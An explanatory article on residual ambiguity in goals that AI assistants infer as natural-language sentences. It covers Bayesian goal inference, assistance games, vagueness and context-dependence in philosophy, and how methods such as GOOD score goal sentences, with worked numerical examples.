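# Residual ambiguity in goals represented as natural-language descriptions

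## Inferring a person's goal as a sentence

Residual ambiguity is the uncertainty about what a person wants that remains after a machine has correctly described the person's goal in a sentence. Some AI assistants work out what a user wants by having a language model write candidate goals, such as "the user wants a vanilla cake for twelve", and ranking them by how well they fit the conversation. The top-ranked sentence may well be true and still permit behavior the user would object to. The subject joins two lines of research. One is the statistical inference of goals from behavior, which is older than language models and for most of its history dealt with exact goals, such as a location on a map, a number, or a word spelled in blocks. The other is the recent practice of writing goals in ordinary language.

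### Hypotheses and evidence

A machine that infers a goal starts from a set of hypotheses, each of them a goal the person might have. This set is its hypothesis space. Every hypothesis g has a prior probability, P(g), which expresses how plausible the goal is before the person has said or done anything. Then some evidence u arrives, an utterance or an action, and the machine estimates how probable that evidence would be if g were the person's goal. This is the likelihood, P(u | g). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior: the probability of each goal once the evidence is in. The procedure is Bayes' rule:

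P(g | u) = P(u | g) · P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) · P(g′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal g′ in the hypothesis space.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), Rachel Ma's master's thesis, gives an example in which a user says "I'd like something sweet" and an assistant is choosing between the goals "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles." Suppose, with invented numbers, that each goal starts with a probability of 0.5, and that one in ten people who want cocoa would say this, compared with one in a hundred who want noodles. Multiplying each goal's starting probability by the chance of the remark gives 0.05 for cocoa and 0.005 for noodles. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of cocoa is about 0.91.

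Actions are evidence in the same way, provided the machine has a model of how people act on their goals. The usual model treats people as roughly rational, usually but not always taking steps that help. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a guessing game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Once "i" is on top of "n" and "k", "pink" comes to mind. If the next move puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes much less likely, because someone spelling it would have no reason to cover a letter they need.

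### The assistance game

An assistance game models this kind of inference as part of cooperation between two parties. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, drawn from a set Θ of possible preferences, and only the person observes θ. The robot knows the prior over Θ and learns about θ from what the person does. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so neither behavior has to be programmed as a separate objective.

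In their example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot's average estimate of θ is m, the expected values are 90m for paperclips, 90(1 − m) for staples and 50 for the mixture, so the mixture is best when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9. Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, she would do slightly better with two paperclips (worth 1.02) than with one of each (worth 1). But if the robot starts with every θ equally likely and treats two paperclips as an expert demonstration of what she would make alone, it concludes only that θ exceeds 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her, when the mixture is worth 50. She does better to make one of each, from which the robot can infer that she values the two about equally.

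Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its posterior over θ. This makes the choice of hypotheses important, because a distinction that none of them captures cannot affect what the robot does.

The goal in the office-supplies game leaves out no such distinction, because θ is a number and a robot that knew it could compute the value of any action. The same holds in far larger games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had used fewer than twenty. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The plan is an exact 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point. Once the assistant has found out the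 grid, no question remains about what the grid means, so a large hypothesis space does not by itself produce residual ambiguity.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Exact goals cause trouble earlier, when a designer has to specify the possible goals. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the goals in the hypothesis space so that they add up to 1. If the true goal isn't among them, all the probability goes to wrong goals.

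Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The arm could learn how much its user cared about the cup's distance from the table, but it had no feature for the cup's tilt. When a person pushed on the arm to keep the cup upright, the standard learning rule attributed the push to distance from the table, changed the weight on that feature, and produced an oscillating path. Carefully tracking uncertainty did not help, because the method estimated which of its hypotheses was correct without checking whether all of them were wrong.

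Their repair is to infer a second unknown, β, along with the hypothesis θ. They model a person's chance of taking an action as proportional to exp(−β · cost), where the cost depends on θ, and β measures how closely the person's behavior fits it. At β = 0 the behavior looks random. In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the user's body, another concern missing from the hypothesis space, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the hypotheses and concentrated on the lowest values of β. A robot can treat that pattern as a warning, and stop to ask or disregard the input. Bobu and colleagues caution that the richer the hypothesis space, the more often some wrong hypothesis will explain a given input tolerably well, so that the mismatch is mistaken for noise. This caution seems to apply strongly to the work that followed, because the space of everything one can say in English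 is about as rich as hypothesis spaces get.

Lengthening the list of goals by hand is of limited use because, as Ma and colleagues argue, no designer can anticipate every variation. The shopping for a plain cake is eggs, milk, sugar and flour, but one user needs gluten-free flour and another wants strawberries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead had their model generate hypotheses as it observed a player spelling a word with lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. The model completed the partial words already on the table, then discarded any completion that made the player's moves irrational. It was nearly as accurate as an exhaustive search and used a fraction of the computation. This worked because letters follow known statistics. There was no comparable way to generate plausible goals for kitchens and offices until language models became available.

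### Goals written as sentences

A language model can write a plausible goal for almost any situation described to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) applied this ability to learning concepts from examples. Each hypothesis is a sentence, and a neural model supplies its prior. Bayes' rule would otherwise require a sum over infinitely many sentences, so the method sums only over the few tens or hundreds that a proposal model has sampled. Agents for everyday tasks now routinely use goal sentences. For a customer-service agent, *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) prompts a language model to state the user's underlying goal in one concise, first-person sentence, giving a single interpretation even if the dialogue is ambiguous. The system then samples possible next actions, assuming that this sentence is the goal.

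Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, gave the practice a formal setting, which they call the open-universe assistance game. They begin with an ordinary assistance game in which the preference θ is a goal g. Each goal has a set S_g, containing the states of the world that satisfy it, and the reward in a state s follows directly:

r(s, g) = 1 if s is in S_g, and 0 otherwise

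They then make one change, replacing the single fixed θ with a set of goals whose number and content can change at every step. The reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. The idea comes from earlier models of decisions under uncertainty in which nobody knows in advance how many objects exist, such as how many products a shop stocks. Here, the number of goals is unknown in advance. For example, a user starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", and adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks a question. As items go into the cart, the corresponding goals drop out of the set.

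Besides being convenient, the change has a basis in psychology. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that people construct their preferences during a conversation, whereas the older games assumed those preferences were already fully formed. Exact inference over an open space of sentences is intractable, so they approximate it with an algorithm named GOOD, in which language models propose, prune and rank the goals. They don't claim that GOOD is optimal or that it converges.

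### The set that the sentence leaves out

In this definition, every step after the inference depends on S_g. Ma and colleagues first use g for a desired shopping cart, so one can check whether a cart is in S_g by comparing it with the desired one. A page later they use g for a sentence, which does not list the states that satisfy it, and they do not say how to determine those states. A user who digests lactose badly and a user with a milk allergy might both say "no dairy", which is one of the paper's own examples, but their sets of acceptable carts differ because the first would be content with lactose-free milk and the second could not drink it.

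Other work has run into the same gap. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning*, computing the likelihood requires comparing a sentence with something that isn't language, such as a number, and the method of comparison has to change with the domain. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested a cooking robot on requests like "sweet" and "breakfast". They first decided by hand which of 30 recipes fitted each of 50 such preferences, so that they had correct answers to score against. In a live trial, a participant asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes, so the robot had to ask whether the participant would use the pan or the bowl. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a task is a natural-language goal g, and some tasks carry a separate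 label recording whether g is underspecified, since an agent can have the exact wording of a goal and still lack what it needs to act.

A *goal sentence* is a natural-language description of what a person wants, which a system uses as one hypothesis about that person's goal. A *reading* is one interpretation of the sentence, precise enough to determine which outcomes satisfy it. *Grounding* links the sentence to outcomes, rewards or actions, and in doing so selects a reading or weighs several. *Residual ambiguity* is the uncertainty about which reading the person means that remains once the system knows the goal sentence. The term covers sentences with several distinct meanings and sentences that are unclear in other ways, for example because they have no sharp boundary.

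Suppose a system has access to someone's files and concludes from the conversation that "the user wants the project folder tidied." Suppose also that this sentence is true and no other candidate description is plausible. The sentence still has two readings: "delete the old files" (D), with probability 0.6, and "move them to an archive" (A), with probability 0.4. Assume it is clear which files are old. D is satisfied only if the old files no longer exist, and A only if they exist somewhere else, so no state satisfies both, even though the project folder itself looks the same in either case.

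More evidence of the kind that produced the goal sentence may not help distinguish between its two readings. For example, users who want the files deleted and users who want them archived are about equally likely to say "this folder is a mess". By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under both readings leaves their relative probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, though it may make the goal sentence itself much more probable.

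*GIST-CMTF* (2026) presents a method for choosing which tools an AI agent may use. It lists four possible end states for the request "take care of this email": the email is summarized, a reply is drafted, a reply is sent, or the email is archived. The method predicts end states from a fixed vocabulary because a natural-language label would not determine which sequence of tools to use.

A system that has identified the goal sentence knows something about the goal, but some uncertainty can remain in what the sentence means. "Tidied" excludes most of what one could do to a folder, and the open-universe game has room for more goals, so if the user adds "keep a copy of everything", the system can rule out reading D. A designer could even have the language model propose D and A as separate hypotheses from the start. Their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, would then form an ordinary posterior, and the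 system could use the usual methods for acting under uncertainty, including leaving the choice to the user. But this works only if the system has noticed that "tidied" could mean either D or A. As long as its hypothesis is "tidied", the posterior stays near 1 and gives it no reason to look further. The more specific hypotheses are also sentences and can be ambiguous too. For example, "Move the old files to an archive" doesn't specify whether the user's colleagues should still be able to open them.

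## How one goal sentence can stand for several goals

In the open-universe game, each goal g has one set of satisfying states, S_g. A sentence with several readings needs a set for each of them. Let S_g^z be the set of states that satisfy the goal sentence g on reading z. The reward then depends on the reading as well as on the state:

r_z(s, g) = 1 if s is in S_g^z, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a system has correctly concluded that "the user wants a light blanket." "Light" can mean not heavy (reading W, for weight) or pale (reading C, for color). The shop has five blankets, so there are five possible outcomes:

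| Blanket | In S_g^W (not heavy)? | In S_g^C (pale)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin, white | yes | yes |
| Thin, cream | yes | yes |
| Thin, navy | yes | no |
| Thick, white | no | yes |
| Thick, navy | no | no |

The thin white and thin cream blankets satisfy both readings, and the thick navy one satisfies neither. The user's intended reading matters only for the thin navy and thick white blankets. The two readings of "tidied", deleting the old files and archiving them, had no outcome in common. How much the sets of outcomes overlap, and whether the person could say which set they want, depend largely on why the sentence is indeterminate.

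### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to invite the employees' children to a party. The word "child" is indeterminate in more than one way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry explains. It is ambiguous in the narrow sense because it has two distinct meanings, offspring of any age and immature offspring. The accountant's 35-year-old son is invited only under the first. The second meaning is vague because it has no sharp boundary, so it is unclear whether to invite a 17-year-old. "Child" is also general, since it covers both boys and girls, but this causes no trouble when the manager is happy to have either.

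The philosopher Kit Fine drew the same distinctions in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) by applying the word "nice" to numbers. Suppose the only rules are that every number above 15 is nice and no number below 13 is. The word is then vague and has too little meaning, because the rules leave 13, 14 and 15 undecided. If "nice" instead has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous and has too much meaning, because the definitions disagree about 15. If its only definition is "above 15", it is general, because it applies to infinitely many numbers but leaves none undecided.

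One test for ambiguity is whether the speaker can resolve it just by saying what they meant. The user can explain that "light" meant pale, which is an ordinary sense of the word. The manager can't make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" in the same way. She can decide to invite only people under eighteen, but the word itself doesn't set that cutoff. So when an assistant asks about an ambiguity, the user usually already knows the answer, while a question about a borderline case may require the user to decide on the spot.

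Sentence structure can be ambiguous too. In "delete the old drafts and notes", "old" may describe only the drafts or both the drafts and the notes, and again the user can say which. Either kind of ambiguity produces a short list of sets, which may overlap a lot or not at all because two meanings of the same words need not be similar. Fine compares an ambiguous sentence to several superimposed pictures, and a vague sentence to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

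A test for generality is to offer the person two outcomes that fit the sentence and ask which they meant. If they truthfully answer that either would do, the sentence is general in that respect, and it describes a single set of outcomes, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a girl who says she wants a toy rather than clothes. She has narrowed the range of gifts without having to choose one, so she can still be surprised. An assistant that treated this openness as uncertainty about her goal would ask her to settle details she had good reason to leave open.

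### Settling what a vague sentence settles

A vague goal sentence can stand for many sets of acceptable outcomes, which usually agree on clear cases and differ on borderline ones. Take a request to have lunch ready "noonish". The word doesn't mean exactly "within ten minutes of noon", but one can represent it by a range of exact limits, such as five, ten or twenty minutes either side. Lunch at 12:02 falls within all of these limits, lunch at 12:15 falls within some, and lunch at 2:30 falls within none.

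Fine built a theory of truth on this idea, known as supervaluation. A sharpening is a way of making a vague expression completely precise, and it is admissible if it respects what the expression already means. According to Fine, a vague statement is true if it is true under every admissible sharpening and false if it is false under every one. Otherwise it is neither. Applied to goals, with each admissible sharpening treated as a reading z, the theory sorts outcomes as follows:

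- s definitely satisfies the sentence if s is in S_g^z for every z;
- s definitely fails it if s is in S_g^z for no z;
- in all other cases, the sentence leaves the matter unsettled.

Fine argues that if borderline statements are labeled "indefinite", no fixed rule can correctly label every combined statement from the labels of its parts alone. His example is a blob of color on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line between the colors makes it both, but "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both combined statements join two indefinite parts, so a rule based only on those labels would give them the same label and get at least one wrong.

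Borderline cases are linked in the same way when someone asks a household robot to put the large boxes in the garage and the rest in the attic. Suppose two boxes are the same size and both are borderline cases of "large". Both belong in the garage under some sharpenings of "large" and in the attic under others. Leaving them in the hall is wrong under every sharpening. So is separating them, because any line drawn by size puts both on the same side. A robot that only marked each box "indefinite" would not rule out either mistake.

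Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence that is true under every sharpening counts as true. Michael Tye objected that a sentence is not true merely because it *would* be true however one made it precise. Others, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a word like "child" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Someone choosing an outcome can mostly ignore this dispute, since an outcome that fits every sharpening will satisfy the person on any of these accounts. Fine himself points out a harder practical problem, which is that borderline cases can have borderline cases of their own. For example, it may be unclear whether "within forty minutes of noon" is an admissible sharpening of "noonish". The list of readings is then unclear too, and an outcome that satisfies every reading on a designer's list may fail one that the designer left off.

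### What the situation supplies

Some words determine a set only with information from the situation. "Large" depends on a comparison class, the things the object is compared with. A room that seats twenty is large for a small law firm but small for a conference center. The linguist Christopher Kennedy describes this as a shift in the standard of comparison. A statement about cost may be true in one conversation but false in another about space missions, where the standard is much higher. "Everything" similarly depends on a domain. When the user with the untidy project folder adds "keep a copy of everything", she presumably means everything in that folder, not everything on her laptop.

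A sentence depends on context if it clearly applies to an object in one conversation and clearly doesn't apply to the same object in another. Vagueness instead produces unclear cases within a single conversation, and specifying the comparison class doesn't remove them all. Some men are still borderline cases of "tall for an eighteenth-century French man."

Some adjectives depend less on a comparison class. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij describes how linguists distinguish relative adjectives, such as "tall", from absolute ones, such as "flat". An absolute adjective typically takes its standard from one end of a scale. The meaning of a request for a dry countertop therefore depends less on the situation than that of a request for a large room.

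Context normally narrows the possible sets to one, apart from borderline cases, and people use it so easily that they rarely notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of "non-toxic ant poison", which shoppers understand to be safe for people and deadly for ants. Goal sentences are especially likely to lose this context because a system writes them as summaries of conversations. "Book a large room" may have been clear during a discussion of a board meeting for fourteen, but a system that keeps only the sentence loses the comparison class for "large".

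The philosopher Charles Travis argues that this dependence goes well beyond words like "large" and "everything". Hansen's *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?* examines one of his cases, in which Hugo and Odile have an apartment with white plaster walls painted beige. If Hugo says "the walls are beige" while they are choosing a rug, he is right. But suppose walls made of beige plaster give off poison gas, and the building's superintendent asks about the walls to decide whether to demolish them. If Hugo gives him the same answer, he is wrong. Travis thinks a word's meaning only limits what people can use it to say, and the rest depends on how a reasonable judge would understand it on that occasion. He doubts that any finite list of contextual facts could replace the judge. If he is right, nobody can write out all the readings of a goal sentence in advance.

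Many of Travis's opponents accept his verdicts on such cases but explain them with conventional theories of meaning. Hansen is more cautious about the verdicts. He and his colleague Chemla tested a similar example from J. L. Austin, in which a driver hurrying to a riot runs over a child's go-cart. Austin thought it obvious that the driver did this intentionally but not deliberately. When the experimenters swapped the two words in the accompanying explanation, readers' reactions reversed, and readers who saw no explanation did not agree with Austin. Hansen believes that redesigned versions of Travis's examples can answer the worry that explanations sway readers' judgments. The worry seems to apply equally to anyone who shows people an explanation before asking them to confirm the "correct" reading of a goal sentence.

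### What nobody thought to mention

A reader can ask "large compared with what?", but other omissions leave no such gap in the sentence. Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, argued that a sentence's literal meaning generally applies only relative to a set of background assumptions. His best-known examples come from later statements of this view, which Recanati (2002) discusses in *The Limits of Expressibility*. A restaurant customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes for granted that it won't arrive at his house or inside a block of concrete, and a waiter who brought it that way would not have carried out the order. Similarly, stabbing the lawn with a knife doesn't carry out an instruction to cut the grass, nor does running a lawnmower over a cake carry out an instruction to cut it. Searle thought that people understand "cut" in these sentences against different assumptions about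 how one treats grass and cake, and he denied that the word is ambiguous.

You can find a background assumption by describing a strange outcome that fits the person's goal sentence and seeing whether they reject it at once, even though they had never considered it. If the sentence were merely general, they would accept either the strange outcome or the ordinary one. Ambiguity differs from both because the speaker usually had one of the meanings in mind from the start.

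Even exact wording rests on unstated assumptions. "Delete every file more than five years old" is hardly vague, but the office manager who says it would be dismayed to lose a six-year-old lease that the company must keep for ten years. On the literal reading, the lease is gone in every state that satisfies the goal, so she would accept none of those states. Other readings require certain old files to be kept, but differ in which ones. The manager could add an exception for the lease, but she could not state all her assumptions this way. Recanati explains that each utterance rests on an indefinite number of assumptions, and any words she adds to express one of them will rest on further assumptions.

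A goal sentence can also be unclear about situations that have not yet arisen. Friedrich Waismann called this open texture, and Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes his explanation that we cannot foresee all the conditions in which we will use a term. One of Waismann's examples was a cat that grows to a gigantic size. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, where his standard example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about toy cars or roller skates. Unlike ordinary vagueness, open texture does not require any borderline cases to exist yet. As Fine notes, "bald" would remain capable of vagueness in a world where every man was either hairy or completely hairless. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* disputes Waismann's account of open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and criticizes him for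 failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. On either view, two readings of a goal sentence can give the same result for every state a system has encountered and a different result for the next one, so a long record of success with the sentence does not show that it has only one reading.

### Criteria without an exchange rate

A person can also name everything they care about without saying how much each thing matters. Suppose a user asks for "the best way to the airport, considering price and time." A bus costs $3 and takes 60 minutes, a shuttle costs $15 and takes 35, and a taxi costs $40 and takes 20. The shuttle saves 25 minutes for an extra $12, or 48 cents a minute. The taxi saves another 15 minutes for an extra $25, or about $1.67 a minute. So the bus is best for someone who values a minute at less than 48 cents, the taxi for someone who values it at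 more than $1.67, and the shuttle for anyone in between.

The test for this ambiguity is to give people all the facts and make sure they agree on what the words mean. If they still choose differently because they weigh the criteria differently, the sentence doesn't specify an exchange rate between the criteria. Each possible rate gives a reading with its own satisfying set. Some options belong to none of these sets. For example, a hired car that costs $45 and takes 25 minutes is slower and more expensive than the taxi, so it is ruled out whatever the user's time is worth.

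In the office-supplies game, θ represented the exchange rate between staples and paperclips, and the robot knew that it did not know this rate. An assistant that has only the sentence "the user wants the best route" may have nothing to remind it that the rate is unknown. The user may not have settled on a rate either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) recounts an argument that, before rankings became dominant, applicants to American law schools read about the schools, visited them and formed their own sense of what they valued in a legal education. Afterwards, they could rely on the ranking without asking themselves what "best" meant to them.

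### When readings conflict

Many of these differences have no practical consequences. If all the employees' children are under ten, the office manager's assistant will produce the same guest list whichever meaning of "child" it adopts and wherever it sets the age limit. A difference matters only if the readings would lead to different choices among the available actions.

An action may have an uncertain result, so let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s. The value of the action on reading z is the probability that it satisfies that reading:

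V_z(a) = Σ P(s | a) · r_z(s, g)

Two readings of a goal sentence *conflict* in a given situation if they rank the available actions differently, meaning that for some pair of actions a and b, one reading ranks a above b and the other does not. This includes cases where the other reading ranks a and b equally.

The blanket example shows why indifference should count. Suppose the shop has only the thin white, thin cream and thick navy blankets. Under both readings of "light", the white and cream blankets are equally good and both are better than the navy, so there is no conflict. A system that considered only weight would do as well as one that considered both meanings. The choice between white and cream is a matter of generality, and adding more pale, thin blankets would widen the user's selection without creating a conflict.

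Adding the thin navy blanket to the options makes the readings conflict, because it is as good as the thin white one on the weight reading but worse on the color reading. A system that considers both readings can still choose the white or the cream blanket and be sure of satisfying the user. If it has considered only weight, it has no reason to avoid the navy one. Weight is then its *default reading*, the reading it adopts when nothing makes it consider others.

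Finally, suppose that only the thin navy and thick white blankets remain. The readings now rank them in opposite orders, and either purchase may be wrong. The user's sentence and its two readings stayed the same throughout while the stock changed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a language model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They accept that models often have to do this to be useful, and they object only when it causes harm. They are mainly concerned with contested public terms, such as "hate speech", and they set aside words that clearly have one correct sense in their context. A user who asks for a light blanket may know which sense is correct, but the system may lack the information to determine it, and it can compare the rankings only if it has both readings available.

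An ambiguity that makes no difference now can quickly start to matter. If every note in a user's folder is old, "delete the old drafts and notes" calls for the same deletions whether "old" describes the notes or only the drafts. But if she then writes a new note and the same instruction runs again that evening, a system that applies "old" only to the drafts will delete it.

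## What a probability over goal sentences measures

A system that infers "the user wants the project folder tidied" usually attaches a number to the sentence, such as 0.95. The meaning of this number depends on how the system calculates it, and it may not be the chance that the system knows what the user wants. GOOD, the algorithm for the open-universe assistance game, has calculated it in two ways. In the original version, a language model role-plays a person with each goal. In the 2026 version, a model compares lists of goals two at a time.

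### Role-playing each goal

The role-play version runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model asks the user a question and the user replies. For each goal g on its list, GOOD then prompts a model to role-play a person who wants g, gives it the transcript so far, and adds up the log probabilities it assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply. The total is the model's log probability that such a person would have used exactly these words. The method needs an open model such as Llama 3, because it requires the probability of text that the model did not generate.

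If π(u, g) is the resulting probability of the reply u, Ma and colleagues define the likelihood as

P(u | g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, g′)

where the sum runs over the goals on the list. This is an unusual definition. A likelihood should add up to 1 over everything that a person with one goal might say, whereas this quantity adds up to 1 over the goals for one reply. It is really the posterior for a system that considers every goal equally probable at the start. The ranking comes out the same, because the denominator is the same for every goal, but the numbers depend on what else is on the list. In the earlier example, "I'd like something sweet" gave cocoa a probability of 0.91 against noodles. If "I want a brownie" joins the list and predicts the remark as well as cocoa does, cocoa drops to about 0.48, though it fits the remark exactly as well as before.

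The published pseudocode also doesn't carry probabilities from one round to the next. It ranks goals by how well they predict the newest reply and uses earlier replies only as context. If a user rules out dairy in round two and talks about candles in round five, GOOD ranks the goals in round five by how well they predict the remark about candles, and relies on having already removed the unsuitable goals.

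The list starts with one entry, "Unspecified", for which the model role-plays a person with no stated goal. Suppose the user says "I'd like something refreshing" when the only goals on the list are cocoa and noodles. A person with no particular goal is more likely to say this than a person who wants either of them, so "Unspecified" ranks first and GOOD has a model propose new goals. GOOD then scores the longer list and takes no action if "Unspecified" still ranks first. Like the β of Bobu and colleagues, the "Unspecified" entry tests whether any of the hypotheses fits. It cannot detect residual ambiguity, because a true sentence with two readings may predict the user's replies very well.

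Finally, a language model chooses the actions. Its prompt contains the most likely goals, information about their likelihoods, the transcript and the available actions. The model must determine which outcomes satisfy the top goal while writing a plan, because no separate step does this.

Other recent systems use similar designs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that typically tracks three to five possible intentions and updates them with a separate likelihood model. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) has a model act as a user with each of several needs, but averages the log probabilities over the tokens of the reply instead of adding them. This greatly changes how confident the system appears. If a ten-token reply is 1,000 times as probable under one need as under another, adding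 gives the first need a probability of 0.999. Averaging reduces the ratio to about 2, so the first need gets only 0.67 if the system exponentiates and rescales the averages.

### Comparing goals in pairs

In the 2026 version of GOOD, each hypothesis is a list of up to eight goals, and the prompt for proposing them specifies a mixture of vague and specific ones. A ranking model receives the transcript and two of these lists, and returns the one that better represents what the person wants, or rates them equally likely or equally unlikely. GOOD makes this comparison for a 30% sample of the possible pairs. Because GOOD needs only the model's answers, it works with commercial models that don't expose the probabilities of arbitrary text.

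GOOD keeps a tally of wins w and losses l for each list, and uses them to form a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about an unknown rate. Here the rate is how often the list wins. The distribution has parameters w + 1 and l + 1, so its mean is

(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

GOOD treats a list as certain enough to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Five wins and no losses are enough, since they give a mean of 6/7, or about 0.857, and a variance of about 0.015. With one loss, a list needs eleven wins. A placeholder list called "Baseline" stands for any goal not yet described, and GOOD removes lists that lose too often. The planning model then receives the certain and uncertain lists, their means and variances, and the transcript.

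A list's win rate measures how often it beats the lists it is compared with, not the probability that it is true. The win rates of competing lists needn't add up to 1, and they depend on the opponents, since five wins over absurd lists count as much as five over close rivals. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyzed a related problem, in which a system learns from comparisons that depend on something it can't observe. The paper proved that the standard method implicitly ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option is preferred to the others. GOOD's tally estimates much the same quantity more directly, for the opponents it samples.

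The variance is also easy to misread, because it falls as comparisons accumulate, even if the user has said nothing new. GOOD's prompt for choosing the next topic of conversation describes a larger variance as more uncertainty about the goal list. If "the user wants the project folder tidied" beats every rival every time, its mean approaches 1 and its variance approaches 0, even though it may still be unclear whether the user wants the old files deleted or archived.

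### The readings inside the likelihood

When a model role-plays someone who wants a folder tidied, it has to represent people who mean different things by that. By the rules of probability, the likelihood of an utterance given a goal sentence is an average over the sentence's readings:

P(u | g) = Σ P(u | g, z) · P(z | g)

The sum runs over the readings z. P(z | g) is the probability that a person whose goal fits the sentence intends reading z, and P(u | g, z) is the probability that a person who intends that reading would say u. In the folder example, P(z | g) is 0.6 for deleting the old files (D) and 0.4 for archiving them (A).

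Suppose the user says, "I may need last year's figures again." People who want the old files deleted rarely say this, so let its probability be 0.05 under D and 0.30 under A. The likelihood for the goal sentence is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15. GOOD computes only this kind of combined likelihood, not the separate terms, so a remark that fits both readings moderately well can get the same likelihood as one that fits one reading well and the other badly.

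Averages of this form are common in statistics. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models in ProteinWorld, an environment where invented classes of protein have hidden attributes. The probability of a measurement given the class is an average over those attributes. The experimenters chose how the attributes vary within each class, so they could calculate the correct answer or approximate it closely. By contrast, nobody has written down how often people who want a folder tidied mean deletion. In GOOD, the model's training implicitly determines how much weight each reading gets, if the model represents the different readings at all. The model might instead role-play only people who want files deleted, making D its default reading. The likelihood would then be 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the user's remark would count against a true sentence.

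A more definite hypothesis leaves fewer interpretations to average over. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), CLIPS, an earlier system that infers goals from actions and instructions together, has a language model score an instruction under each hypothesized plan. A plan to delete certain files settles whether to delete or archive them.

Scores from either version of GOOD may also mislead when goal sentences overlap. Anyone who wants the old files archived wants the folder tidied in some sense, so "tidied" can't be less probable than "move the old files to an archive." But if these are the only two goals on the role-play version's list, the user's remark about last year's figures gives "tidied" a score of 0.15 and "archive" a score of 0.30, which rescale to probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The calculation treats the two goals as mutually exclusive, although archiving the files is a special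 case of tidying the folder.

A system that waits until it is certain has the opposite problem. Suppose that "tidied" has a true probability of 0.95. Deletion then has a probability of 0.57 and archiving 0.38. If the threshold for the probability of being true is 0.85, only the vague sentence passes. A sentence that says less about what the user wants is more likely to be true. GOOD applies its threshold to win rates, and its ranking model may well rank a specific list above a vague one, so it won't always behave like this. Its planning prompt also allows further conversation if the goal lists are "too vague", but no number in the prompt measures vagueness.

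### How much uncertainty lies inside the sentence

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if one possibility is certain and 1 for an even choice between two. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Let G be the uncertain goal sentence and Z its uncertain reading. Their joint entropy splits into two parts:

H(G, Z) = H(G) + H(Z | G)

H(G) is the uncertainty about which sentence is correct. H(Z | G) is the average uncertainty that remains about the reading once the sentence is known, so it measures residual ambiguity.

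Suppose "the user wants the project folder tidied" has a probability of 0.95, and its only rival, "the user wants the project folder copied to a laptop", has 0.05. Treat the rival as having a single reading. The uncertainty about the sentence is

H(G) = −(0.95 · log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 · log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

A choice between readings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of about 0.97 bits. This choice arises only if the first sentence is correct, which has probability 0.95, so H(Z | G) is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92 bits. The total entropy is 1.21 bits, and about three quarters of it comes from the choice between readings of that sentence.

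The share grows as the system becomes surer of the sentence:

| Probability of "tidied" | H(G) | H(Z given G) | Total | Share inside the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 92% |

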